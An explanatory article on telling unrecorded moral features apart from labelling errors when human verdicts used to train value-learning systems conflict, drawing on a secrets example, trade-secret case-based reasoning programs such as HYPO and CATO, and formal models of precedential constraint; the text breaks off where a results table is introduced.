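# Telling a missing moral feature from label noise when value labels conflict

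## Conflicting verdicts and what can cause them

Some AI systems learn values from examples instead of written rules. People read descriptions of situations and label each one, for instance as "permissible" or "wrong". A learning program then searches for a pattern that reproduces those judgments and extends to situations nobody has judged. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this to the work of a judge, where past decisions supply a pattern that limits how the next case can be decided.

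People sometimes give opposite verdicts on two situations that have the same description in the program's data. Someone may have made a mistake, or the people may hold different moral standards. The situations may also differ in a morally important way that the data doesn't record, in which case both verdicts can be correct and the problem is the incomplete data. Each cause needs a different fix, so the system's maintainers have to find out which one applies.

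### How a system learns from judged cases

A verdict is the judgment a person makes about a case (machine-learning writers say "label"), and a labeller is the person who makes it. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) describe the basic method in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers pick out features of moral dilemmas, ask people to judge the dilemmas, and use the features and judgments to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A feature is any property of a case that someone can record. For the allocation of a donor kidney, the features might include the chance that the patient's body rejects the organ and how urgently the patient needs it. Even in so narrow a domain, it is hard to decide which features belong on the list. For example, Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it matters that one candidate has given a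 large sum to medical research.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a system that starts from 300 scenarios and the judgments of 101 participants. The system groups scenarios whose judgments spread in similar ways, then extracts yes-or-no features of the context that help explain the grouping. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowd verdicts that takes in plain English instead of a table of features. On situations held back from training, its answers matched the crowd's 92.8% of the time. Delphi answers that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. If the training data had kept only the first three words of each description, the same sensible verdicts would look like disagreement about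 whether killing a bear is wrong.

### The running example

An example system judges whether someone may reveal a secret, using four recorded features. H (revealing the secret would prevent serious harm) and A (an authority asks for the information) count for revealing it. P (the person promised secrecy) and S (the information is intimate) count against. A factor is a feature that counts for the same side whenever it is present. A dimension is a feature that comes in degrees, with a direction in which it favours one side; the severity of a harm would be one. A case's profile is its full set of recorded features, and the system treats two cases with the same profile as the same case. The case base is the set of all judged cases.

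Labellers read a written account of each case, but the system keeps only the four factors and the verdict. Its case base holds 400 cases with the profile {H, P}, meaning that revealing the information would prevent serious harm, the person promised secrecy, no authority asks and the information isn't intimate. The verdict is "permissible" in 240 cases (60%) and "wrong" in 160 (40%). The system does not record whether the harm is imminent.

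Verdicts conflict when they cannot all be right given the recorded features and some rule of consistency. The rule used here is the least demanding one, that cases with the same profile should get the same verdict. Under stricter rules drawn from legal precedent, verdicts on cases with different profiles can also conflict. Even under the least demanding rule, each of the 240 "permissible" verdicts conflicts with each of the other 160, which makes 38,400 conflicting pairs. A better learning method won't help, because a learned rule that uses only the profile must give all 400 cases the same answer. The most accurate such rule answers "permissible" every time and contradicts the labellers in 160 cases.

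### Like cases and like verdicts

The split is a problem because, under a principle philosophers call supervenience, two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the principle with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it matched the first in every other way, including the amount, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that we must accept some arbitrary variation in physical facts but cannot admit it in our judgments of right and wrong. The everyday form of the idea is the demand to treat like cases alike.

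Philosophers disagree about supervenience, including whether it holds purely because of what moral words mean and whether it applies across possible worlds or only within each one. A strong version rules out two possible worlds with the same facts and different moral principles. A weak version requires only consistency within each world, which is enough here because the four hundred cases about secrets all come from this world.

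The dispute over what counts as a difference matters more. Any two real cases differ at least in who kept the secrets. If that counted, no two verdicts could ever violate supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a plausible restriction to repeatable properties, which more than one individual could have. Being a secret about an attack due tonight is repeatable, but being Maria's secret is not. Many repeatable properties, such as the day of the week, are morally irrelevant too. Supervenience guarantees that a relevant difference exists but doesn't identify it.

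If one of the 400 cases is judged permissible and another wrong, and both verdicts are correct by the same moral standard, then by supervenience the cases differ in some respect that matters to that standard. Since they share every feature the system records, the difference is in something it does not record. It follows that if there is no such difference, either at least one verdict is mistaken or the two verdicts are based on different standards.

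None of this shows that a labeller is inconsistent. Under one version of supervenience, which concerns judgments, anyone who treats two circumstances as morally different while believing them identical makes a mistake. A labeller who read in one account that the attack was due that night, and in another that it might come within the year, did not make that mistake, because the two cases were identical only in the system's records and the labeller never believed they were the same.

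In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) built this reasoning into a program that works out moral principles in dialogue with ethicists. The program represents each case as a list of numbers for how much an action satisfies or violates certain duties. When two cases with the same numbers have opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. If both verdicts stand, the ethicists must supply either a feature that appears in only one of the cases or a wider range of degrees for an existing feature.

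Their examples about automated cars can show both repairs. In each, the car must decide whether to take control from a speeding driver. The verdict is to leave the driver in charge if they are rushing a passenger to hospital, but to take over if they are far over the limit for no apparent reason. If the only features are respect for the driver's autonomy (−1 for taking control, +1 for not) and keeping to the speed limit (+1 for taking control, −1 for not), the two cases get identical scores. Adding a feature for preventing imminent harm to people separates them, because it favours leaving the driver in charge on the way to hospital. Adding a second grade of speeding also separates them, because it scores the other driver's violation as −2.

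### The possible causes

A labeller may have made a mistake. Someone near the end of a long session might miss the word "not" in "promised not to tell", or click the wrong button. A verdict is label noise when it differs from the one the labeller's own standard supports. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes such noise to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and errors by participants or administrators.

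Estimates of how common label noise is vary widely. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among labellers, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist sorted 2,574 tweets by the likely reason people had disagreed about whether they were offensive, and attributed 12 of the disagreements to sloppiness. That count included only plainly wrong labels, and the dataset's makers had already screened out careless workers. A second linguist agreed only moderately with the first about the reasons (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Neither estimate comes from verdicts about secrets. Still, for slips alone to split the 400 cases 60 to 40, labellers would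 have to get two cases in five wrong, which is not far from guessing.

A missing feature, the main concern of this inquiry, is a property that bears on the right verdict, differs between the conflicting cases and goes unrecorded. Perhaps most labellers who answered "permissible" had read about a harm due that night, while the others had read about one months away, with time to persuade the friend to speak up. In a clear example from Conitzer and colleagues, a runaway train will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it, in which case it will kill one other person. In a game tree, game theory's standard diagram of choices and outcomes, the two options are exactly symmetrical, so the diagram cannot show the difference between allowing a death and causing one. Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one option at each decision as the passive one.

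The missing feature isn't always so easy to name. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, reports years of classroom polls on runaway-trolley cases in which intervening always saves five people and leaves one dead. About 80% of his students would pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto one worker, but about 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Using the man as a means doesn't seem to explain the difference, since about 80% also approve of diverting the trolley onto a loop where only the worker's body stops it from coming round to hit the five. Muscular force doesn't seem to explain it either, because 60% to 70% reject beckoning a man onto the track from a distance. Luring someone by a gesture doesn't settle the matter, since 70% to 90% accept waving five workers out of danger when the same wave draws another man to his death.

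Trust did line up with the verdicts. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, and about as much as before in the other cases. Railton calls the polls only suggestive, and the loss of trust could as easily result from judging the act wrong as cause that judgment. The pattern of verdicts has barely changed since the 1970s, which carelessness would not easily explain.

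Sometimes the system records the right feature too coarsely. H is a yes-or-no entry, and "serious harm" covers both a broken arm and a murder. If labellers allow the promise to be broken when the harm is a murder but not when it is a broken arm, their verdicts conflict under {H, P} even though the relevant property is already on the list. The system then needs to record severity as a dimension.

Labellers with different standards can produce the same split even when nothing is wrong with the records. Some may think it is right to break a promise to prevent any serious harm, and others that it is right only when a life is at risk. The two groups will still disagree when they see the same complete account. Sandri and colleagues attributed the disagreement over 1,699 of their 2,574 disputed tweets to this kind of subjectivity, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models such disagreement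 as several valid individual truths instead of error around a single one.

The last candidate is a model too simple to use the features it has. Suppose everyone agrees that preventing serious harm (H) justifies breaking a promise (P) but not exposing intimate information (S), while an authority's request (A) justifies exposing intimate information but not breaking a promise. Then {H, P} and {A, S} are permissible, and {H, S} and {A, P} are wrong. The four profiles are all different, so their labels do not conflict. But a model that adds a fixed weight for each factor and answers "permissible" when the total exceeds a threshold cannot fit all four verdicts. The two permissible profiles together contain each factor once, as do the two wrong ones, so their combined totals are equal. To fit the verdicts, the permissible total would have to exceed twice the threshold and the wrong total would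 not. The model will therefore misjudge at least one profile, and its errors will resemble noise to anyone who looks only at them.

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, classes both this failure and the missing feature as representation errors, and treats mislabelling separately. His scheme assumes that each case has a single correct answer, so it has no separate category for differing standards. Checking the profiles is enough to rule out an overly simple model for the 400 secrets, since they all share one profile. The other causes are harder to tell apart. Meek shows that one cannot in general tell a mistaken verdict from a missing feature from the labels alone. Several causes can also occur together, since about 40% of the tweets that Sandri and colleagues examined fell under more than one category.

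### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose imminence does explain the split, but the system's maintainers treat the 160 minority verdicts as noise. The system then learns "permissible" for every {H, P} case and approves of breaking a promise months before that is necessary. Reporting a 60% probability instead would not fix this, because the right answer in each kind of case is close to certain once someone knows how near the harm is. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns of a similar loss when the minority is a group of people, because methods that treat consensus as correct risk dropping valid labels from smaller groups. Xu and Jurgens point out that experts can be in the minority too.

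Conitzer and colleagues observe that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes, and that a classifier may do well to overrule some of the labels it learned from. This reasoning holds when the mistakes are scattered and most people get each kind of case right.

The opposite error is to invent a moral distinction to explain a labelling mistake. Suppose one tired labeller answered "wrong" to a whole batch of cases, and the batch happened to concern secrets between colleagues. A search through the written accounts would find that "the two people work together" goes with "wrong". If the system recorded this as a factor, one labeller's mistakes would count against every later warning about a colleague.

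## Describing cases by factors and comparing them, as legal systems do

A recorded feature may already explain why two cases got different verdicts, so it makes sense to check for one before looking for a missing feature. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have built programs to compare cases this way, mostly for American trade-secret disputes. In these disputes, one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. The plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant obtained or used it wrongfully.

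### How HYPO and CATO record a case

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO, the most influential of these programs, in 1987. It held 33 cases and compared them along 13 dimensions. The dimension for security measures had eight points, running from minimal precautions, which favour the defendant, to nondisclosure agreements with employees, which favour the plaintiff. Ten of the other dimensions could take only two values, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021).

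Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side. A person reads the court's opinion and decides which factors are present, and the program works only from those factors. Each factor has a rationale. Factor F1, for example, applies when the plaintiff disclosed its information while negotiating with the defendant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a study of how language models reason with CATO's factors, explains that F1 counts for the defendant because the plaintiff gave its property away.

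Heng Zheng codes three real cases by their factors in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021). In *Mason*, the plaintiff sued the Jack Daniel Distillery over his recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade.

| Factor | Favours | *Yokana* (defendant won) | *American Precision* (plaintiff won) | *Mason* (to be decided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | | | Yes |
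| F6 Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | | | Yes |
| F7 Plaintiff's ex-employee brought development materials along | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | |
| F10 Plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | | |
| F15 Only the plaintiff made the product | Plaintiff | | | Yes |
| F16 Others could learn the information by reverse engineering (studying the product) | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
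| F21 Defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | | Yes | Yes |

If the cases were coded only for F7 and F16, *Yokana* and *American Precision* would have the same profile but opposite verdicts, like the 400 secrets. But *Yokana* also has a factor for the defendant (F10), *American Precision* also has one for the plaintiff (F21), and each side won the case where it had the extra factor. These factors are enough to remove the conflict, although they don't prove that the courts decided on those grounds.

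### Arguing in three steps

HYPO and CATO produce the arguments that good lawyers might make, in three steps, but don't decide which side should win. Zheng shows how this works by treating *Mason* as undecided.

The defendant begins by citing *Yokana*, which a defendant won and which shares F16 with *Mason*.

The plaintiff can answer by distinguishing *Yokana* on four factors. *Mason* has three factors for the plaintiff that *Yokana* lacks (F6, F15 and F21), and it lacks one of *Yokana*'s factors for the defendant (F10). Pointing out that the cases also differ on F7 would only hurt Mason, because the plaintiff in *Yokana* had that advantage and still lost, while Mason doesn't have it.

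The plaintiff can also cite a counterexample, a case with the opposite outcome that is at least as close to the new one. HYPO treats one precedent as closer than another only if it shares with the new case every feature the other shares, plus at least one more. Sharing a larger number of features is not enough. *American Precision* is closer to *Mason* than *Yokana* is, because it shares F16 and F21 with *Mason*, while *Yokana* shares only F16.

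In the last step, the defendant distinguishes *American Precision*. The plaintiff there had F7 in its favor, which Mason lacks. Mason also disclosed his recipe in negotiations (F1), which that plaintiff had not done. The actual court found for Mason.

Suppose two sides argue about one of the 400 secrets with the profile {H, P} (serious harm and a promise). One side cites a case with the same profile and the verdict "permissible". The other side finds no difference between the two, so it cites one of the 160 cases with the same profile and the verdict "wrong". The first side can't distinguish that case either. The argument stops there, because these programs can distinguish cases only by factors that a person has already listed. If the real difference is whether the harm is imminent, and no one has listed imminence, neither side can bring it up.

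### Emphasising and downplaying a difference

Some recorded differences between cases matter less than they seem to, and CATO can generate arguments about how much they matter. It arranges its factors under more abstract ones, which sit under the legal issues a court has to settle. Each lower factor is a reason for or against the abstract factor above it. For example, a signed nondisclosure agreement is a reason to find that there was an express confidentiality agreement, and a waiver of confidentiality cancels that reason.

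Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives a small example of this. In the precedent, which the plaintiff won, the defendant got the secret by deception. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee. The plaintiff cites the precedent, and the defendant objects that nobody was deceived this time. The plaintiff can downplay the difference because deception and bribery are both improper ways to get information, and either supports the same abstract factor. If the new case involved no bribery or other improper means, the defendant could emphasise the difference instead, because the new claim would lack a whole part of the earlier one.

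Bench-Capon shows that without this structure, the formal rules for substituting and cancelling factors also let the plaintiff reply that the bribery makes up for the ease of reverse engineering, even though the two are separate concerns. Someone who knows the law then has to pick out the replies that make sense.

A hierarchy can also group factors that should stay separate. Suppose the maintainers of the secrets system put the promise (P) and the intimacy of the information (S) under one abstract factor, "duty to keep quiet". A permissible {H, P} case and a wrong {H, S} case would then look inconsistent. If labellers weigh promises and intimacy differently, the grouping created that conflict.

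### When the factors get a case wrong

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley used this approach to build Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that predicts outcomes. It divides a dispute into five issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the plaintiff kept it secret. It uses factors to decide which side each issue favors, then combines the results using logical rules taken from the Restatement of Torts, an authoritative summary of American case law.

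On 184 cases, IBP predicted the right winner 91.8% of the time and abstained once. A program that learned rules from the same kind of data scored 88%. A version of CATO scored 77% with 22 abstentions, and a version of HYPO scored 67.9% with 50. These scores count abstentions as failures, which is harsh on CATO and HYPO, older programs that their builders never meant for prediction. When HYPO gave an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time.

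So 26 well-chosen factors are enough to predict most cases in this area of law. IBP still didn't predict about 15 cases correctly, and the overall score doesn't show whether the cause was a missing factor, a coding mistake or an odd decision by the court. The score may also overstate how good the factor list is, since the analysts had already studied 148 of the 184 cases for CATO. Later programs also passed 90%, but only on a subset of the cases, because most of the codings never became available to other researchers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a wrong prediction came from a coding mistake.

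The builders tried several repairs besides adding factors. IBP gives factors different strengths. A "weak" factor, one that increases its side's chance of winning by less than 20% over the baseline, cannot raise an issue by itself. IBP also leaves out one of CATO's factors.

Bench-Capon kept the list of factors but changed what one of them counts towards. In the scheme he started from, security measures (F6) bore on whether the plaintiff kept the information secret, and ease of reverse engineering (F16) bore on whether it was valuable. Nothing offset F16 on value, so a plaintiff with good security but an easily copied product would lose. Yet the court in *Mason* had weighed the ease of copying the recipe against the other evidence that it was a trade secret. Bench-Capon went back to the wording of that opinion and let F6 count towards value as well. The lesson for someone who maintains a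 set of moral verdicts is to reread the accounts and check how the existing features combine before adding a new one.

Sometimes the list of factors is too short. CATO's larger collection of cases added factors with no counterpart in HYPO, mostly about fair and unfair ways of finding out a secret. HYPO's style of argument can also hint that something is missing. A plaintiff who is weak on one dimension can cite an earlier plaintiff who was just as weak and still won. If cases at the same point on a dimension have had different outcomes, another dimension may explain the difference.

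Opposite decisions in similar cases don't prove that the record is missing a factor. In *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon picture cases plotted by how far each factor applies. They expect clear regions at the extremes and a mix of opposite decisions in between, and they don't expect anyone to find a sharp line through the mix. The cases in a mixed region may therefore be close calls.

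The right list of factors also changes over time. American police may search a car without a warrant in some circumstances. The case usually credited with that exception, *Carroll v. United States*, doesn't mention privacy, but a later one, *South Dakota v. Opperman*, stresses it. Coding *Carroll* for privacy may be a mistake, since its judges never discussed it. In *Accommodating Change*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat such shifts as something the designers of a legal system have to plan for. The same difficulty would arise if the maintainers of the secrets system added imminence to their features, since some older accounts may not mention how soon the harm would come.

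### Coding choices that create or hide conflicts

Whether two verdicts conflict depends partly on how someone has chosen to write the cases down.

**Yes-or-no entries or degrees.** The Restatement lists six things to consider in deciding whether information is a trade secret. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that none of them has a yes-or-no answer, because they concern things like the *extent* of the security measures. In another version of Prakken's example, the precedent involved restricted entry for visitors, and ten people had learned the secret. In the new case, access to the premises was only controlled, and 20 people had learned the secret. Yes-or-no coding would record "security measures" and "disclosed to outsiders" for both cases, hiding that the second plaintiff is worse off on each count. If the cases had opposite verdicts and matched in everything else, the coding would produce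 a conflict that isn't in the facts.

Recording a factor in fine degrees can hide a conflict. Suppose one plaintiff loses when 10 outsiders know the secret, and another wins when 11 know it and all else is equal. The weaker plaintiff won, but a rule that compares only cases with identical profiles won't flag the pair. The rule also has to use the direction of the dimension, which here is that a plaintiff's case gets weaker as more outsiders know the secret. Prakken notes that people often find it hard to say at what point a dimension stops favouring one side. His proposed model only requires them to say which side a change favours.

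If a case doesn't list "disclosed to outsiders", there may have been no disclosures, or there may be no information about them. Prakken proves that this difference doesn't affect which decisions are forced under the simplest formal model of precedent, but that it can under a more refined model. He also cites Rissland and Ashley's argument that the absence of a factor should count for the other side only if judges have treated it that way. CATO has one pair of factors of this sort, F6 for adequate security measures and F19 for none. Many cases have neither, which suggests that middling security doesn't help either side.

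*Logical Comparison of Cases* reserves the word "distinction" for a property of one case that the other case rules out, and uses a separate name when the other case leaves the property open. In the secrets system, {H, P} is supposed to mean that no authority asks for the information and that it isn't intimate, but a coder who leaves both entries blank because the account doesn't mention them produces the same profile. Some of the 400 cases might therefore differ in a feature that the system already has. Recording "yes", "no" and "not stated" separately would show how many.

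With 26 yes-or-no factors there are about 67 million possible profiles, so two whole cases seldom match, and almost any difference can be a reason to set a precedent aside. Bench-Capon prefers to compare cases one issue at a time. Each issue in his scheme depends on at most five entries, so it has at most 32 combinations, and he estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every issue. A court deciding a bribery case can then look to *Mason* on whether information that others could copy still counts as a trade secret, even though the claim in *Mason* was about a breach of confidence.

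Splitting the issues can therefore expose conflicts that irrelevant differences had hidden. It can also show what labellers disagree about. A labeller who calls a disclosure "wrong" might think the person should have kept the promise, or that the person was right to speak but told too many people. If labellers gave a verdict on each question, the maintainers could see which one they disagree on.

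**Intermediate factors.** CATO has a middle layer between the basic factors and the main issues, and legal theorists disagree about whether decisions at that level should bind later cases. Canavotto and Horty argue that they can in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), using a family example. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and she was inattentive in class. Her mother, Jo, decides that Emma behaved at home and that this outweighs her misbehaviour at school, so Jo lets her have ice cream. Then Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks his father for ice cream too.

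If the family records only the basic facts, Jo's decision has no bearing on Max, because it doesn't rank making a bed against interrupting a teacher. If it also records "behaved at home" and "misbehaved at school", the two requests are the same and refusing Max would be inconsistent. In the discussion that Canavotto and Horty quote, Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors aren't part of the law, that analysts invented them to model how judges reason, and that judges might not recognise them. Canavotto and Horty don't dispute this for trade secrets, but reply that people often do agree on intermediate factors in other areas, such as family life. They accept that these factors have little force where people don't agree on them.

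Their other example works in reverse. Emma folded her clothes, was inattentive in class and handed in her homework, and she gets ice cream. Max did the same but didn't hand in his homework, and he gets none. With only the basic facts and Jo's stated reason, folded clothes, the decisions conflict, because that reason outweighed inattention in Emma's case but not in Max's. Adding the middle layer removes the conflict, because the homework kept Emma's inattention from amounting to misbehaviour at school. Canavotto and Horty call the homework an "enabler", meaning that it affects whether another reason succeeds without itself being a reason for ice cream.

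This matters for the search for missing features, because CATO's format can only represent features that favour one side or the other. In the secrets system, "nobody else can give the warning" might be an enabler. It is hardly a reason to reveal anything in itself, but without it the harm may not justify breaking the promise. Moral labellers also have no statute that fixes a middle layer. The maintainers can use such a layer to find pairs of verdicts worth a second look, but they should ask the labellers whether they accept the grouping before calling either verdict a mistake.

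### Errors in reading factors from text

These comparisons assume that the entries are correct, but even experts make mistakes. At one point Zheng's chapter swaps the winners of *Yokana* and *American Precision*, so the plaintiff with the weaker case appears to win and the one with the stronger case appears to lose. A reader who had only those two lines might look for a hidden factor that helped the defendant in *American Precision*, even though the conflict came from a typing error.

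Coding by hand is also slow. Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, cite its cost as an obstacle to wider use of these programs. Their system for finding factors in case texts automatically, SMILE, did noticeably worse at that task than IBP did at predicting outcomes from factors that people had entered. The expert-coded collection has stayed small. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of 172 trade-secret cases, drawn from those used in HYPO, CATO and their successors.

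Language models can now do much of this reading. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had one model write thousands of short passages, each illustrating a CATO factor. A second model labelled them and a third settled disagreements. In a human check of 220 passages, done with the models' labels hidden, 217 of the labels matched, an error rate of about 1.4%. They also found that a simple classifier could detect all 26 factors almost without error from the internal activity of three small open models.

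Those passages were easy to classify, however. They were two to four sentences long, and Zhang and Ashley discarded any in which the models had not confirmed the intended factor. A program that counted words and word pairs did nearly as well as the one that read the models' internal activity, so the wording itself revealed the factors. Court opinions are longer and often involve several factors. Some factors are also easy to confuse, such as F16, which applies if someone *could* have reverse-engineered the product, and F25, which applies if the defendant did.

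Even a low error rate per entry can affect many cases. If each of a case's 26 entries had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrong, about 30% of cases would contain at least one error. With four entries per case, as in the secrets system, a 5% error rate per entry would affect about 19% of cases.

A coding error can look like a missing feature. Suppose the information was intimate in 50 of the 160 "wrong" cases and the coder overlooked it. Those cases belong under {H, P, S}, and the existing features are enough to explain why their verdicts differ from the majority's.

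The maintainers can check for this by having someone reread the accounts and code the four factors again without seeing the verdicts, since a reader who knows that a labeller answered "wrong" may look harder for a reason against disclosure. In the running example, the second reading confirms the profile {H, P} for all 400 cases, and the split of 240 to 160 remains.

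## Finding the conflicts with the logic of precedent

The verdicts on the 400 secrets conflict because the secrets' profiles match exactly, but verdicts on cases with different profiles can conflict too. Suppose labellers say that someone may break a promise of secrecy to give an authority intimate information it has asked for ({A, P, S}). It would be strange if they also said that it was wrong to break the promise when the information isn't intimate ({A, P}), because there is then one fewer reason to keep quiet. A search for matching profiles would miss this conflict.

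Legal theorists have worked out rules for finding such conflicts. The philosopher John Horty set out two of them in 2011, the result model and the reason model. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) relates the reason model to earlier work in AI and law.

### The result model

Under the result model, a verdict settles every later case that is at least as strong for the side that won. When cases are described by factors, a later case is at least as strong if it has all the winning side's factors from the earlier case and adds none for the losing side. A "permissible" verdict on {A, P, S} therefore forces the same verdict on {A, P}, which drops a reason for silence, and on {H, A, P, S}, which adds a reason for speaking. It doesn't force a verdict on {H, P}, because no authority asks for the information there.

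Let W and L be the factors for the winning and losing sides in the earlier case, and let W′ and L′ be the factors for those same sides in the later case. The earlier verdict carries over if W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L, where ⊆ means "is contained in". The number of factors on each side doesn't matter, since one factor may outweigh several. Horty and Bench-Capon point out that this number also depends partly on how the analyst divides up the facts.

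Two verdicts conflict if one forces the opposite of the other, and a case base is inconsistent if it contains such a pair. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) show that the forcing is always mutual, so we can't tell from the pair alone which verdict to doubt. For example, if "permissible" on {A, P, S} means that {A, P} must be permissible, then "wrong" on {A, P} means that {A, P, S} must be wrong.

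Two other cases don't conflict under the result model. In case 1, {H, A, P}, revealing the secret would prevent serious harm (H), an authority asks for it (A), and the person promised to keep it (P). The verdict is "permissible". In case 2, {H, P, S}, the harm and the kind of promise are the same, but no authority asks and the information is intimate (S). The verdict is "wrong". The verdicts are consistent because case 2 lacks a factor that favoured revealing the secret in case 1 (A) and adds one against revealing it (S).

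Prakken turns this into a test that compares two cases with opposite verdicts by listing the factors that favoured the winner in either case and are missing from the other. For cases 1 and 2, the list is A and S, and either factor might explain why the verdicts differ. If the list is empty, the verdicts conflict.

### The reason model

The reason model also includes the reason for each verdict. A reason is a set of factors, all present in the case and all favouring the side that won. Suppose the labeller in case 1 answered "permissible" because of the harm (H), and the labeller in case 2 answered "wrong" because of the promise (P). Case 1 then implies that H outweighs P, and case 2 implies the reverse, so the two cases conflict under the reason model even though they did not under the result model.

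The formal version turns each verdict into a ranking, called a priority ordering. Let R be the reason for a verdict and L, as before, the losing side's factors in that case. The verdict ranks every set of the winning side's factors that contains R above every subset of L. Case 1 ranks {H} above {P}. It also ranks {H, A} above {P}, because adding support to a winning reason can't weaken it. Case 2 ranks {P} and {P, S} above {H}. A case base is inconsistent if its verdicts together rank some set U above a set V and also V above U.

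Suppose someone records the reason in case 1 as {H, A} instead of {H}. The verdict then implies only that the harm and the authority's request together outweigh the promise. This is compatible with case 2, so the conflict disappears. Recording the reason in case 2 as {P, S} would have the same effect. Neither change alters the facts or the verdicts, so a conflict under the reason model can be an artefact of how someone recorded the reasons.

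A reason with more factors generally commits the labeller to less. If every reason includes all the factors on the winning side, the reason model finds exactly the same conflicts as the result model. Shorter reasons can only add conflicts. A conflict under the result model therefore can't be due to the wording of the reasons, but it can still be due to a badly chosen list of factors.

This matters because good records of reasons are scarce. Horty and Bench-Capon assume in their theory that the rule behind each decision is plain, but they acknowledge that judges rarely, if ever, state it. Many collections of moral judgments contain only verdicts. Van Woerkom and colleagues use the result model for machine-learning data because the reason model needs more information than a training example contains. If the maintainers of the secrets system do collect reasons, they should ask a follow-up question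 before they report a conflict. In case 1, they could ask whether the harm would have been enough if no authority had asked. If the labeller says no, the reason was {H, A}.

### Checking every pair

The definition of inconsistency covers every pair of opposing sets of factors. If one side has m factors and the other has n, there are 2^(m+n) such pairs (Canavotto, 2022, *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*). The secrets system has only 16 pairs, but CATO's 26 factors make about 67 million.

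Canavotto also describes a shortcut that compares cases instead. A case base is inconsistent exactly when two of its cases have opposite verdicts and each case's reason is also present in the other. H, the reason in case 1, is present in case 2, and P, the reason in case 2, is present in case 1. If the reason in case 1 is {H, A}, the test finds no conflict, because A is missing from case 2.

The shortcut works because a contradiction always comes from two verdicts. Suppose the verdict in one case, with reason R₁, ranks V above U, and the verdict in a second case, with reason R₂, ranks U above V. By the definition of the ranking, V contains R₁, and all of V was present in the second case because that verdict ranked V below U. So R₁ was present in the second case. By the same argument, R₂ was present in the first case.

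To check a whole case base, a program compares each "permissible" case with each "wrong" case. With p cases on one side and q on the other, that takes p × q comparisons, so the 184 trade-secret cases used to test IBP would need at most 92 × 92, or 8,464. The work grows with the square of the number of cases, whereas under the direct method it doubles with every new factor. When a new verdict arrives, the program needs to compare it only with the verdicts on the other side. The same program can apply the result model if it treats all the winning side's factors as the reason.

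The method doesn't chain rankings together. As noted earlier, no set of fixed weights could fit these four verdicts: {H, P} and {A, S} are permissible, while {H, S} and {A, P} are wrong. In each case only one factor favours the winner, so H outweighs P, P outweighs A, A outweighs S and S outweighs H. These rankings form a circle, but no two verdicts conflict, because each ranks a different pair of factors. Whether the circle is a mistake depends on whether priorities among moral reasons have to be transitive, meaning that if H outweighs P and P outweighs A, then H must outweigh A. Horty and Bench-Capon mention a compromise from earlier work that allows chaining only among factors that promote the same value.

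### Features that come in degrees

The result model extends naturally to dimensions, with a factor treated as a dimension that has two values. A later case is at least as strong for a side if it is at least as favourable to that side on every dimension.

For example, van Woerkom and colleagues consider judgments about who is likely to commit another crime, assuming that being younger and having more earlier offences both raise the risk. If someone rates a 40-year-old with three earlier offences as high risk, a 35-year-old with five must also be high risk, so a "low risk" rating for the younger person would conflict with the first rating. Similarly, if the secrets system recorded the severity of the harm from 1 to 10, a labeller who allowed a broken promise at severity 4 could not forbid it at severity 7, all else being equal.

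These comparisons assume that a dimension favours the same side in every case, which isn't always true. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote an example in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but heat and rain together are a reason to go. Horty and Bench-Capon handle such examples by recording the combination as a separate factor.

### How consistent real data are

Van Woerkom and colleagues wrote a program that applies the result model to ordinary machine-learning data. Its main output is a consistency percentage, the share of cases whose label doesn't conflict with any other case's label. It also finds what they call landmarks, which are cases whose label doesn't follow from any other case in the data.

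The program needs a direction for every feature, and the researchers estimated these from the data in two ways. The first measures the correlation between each feature and the labels separately. The second uses logistic regression to estimate the effects of all the features together. The table gives the results for both, with the number of landmarks based on the logistic regression directions.

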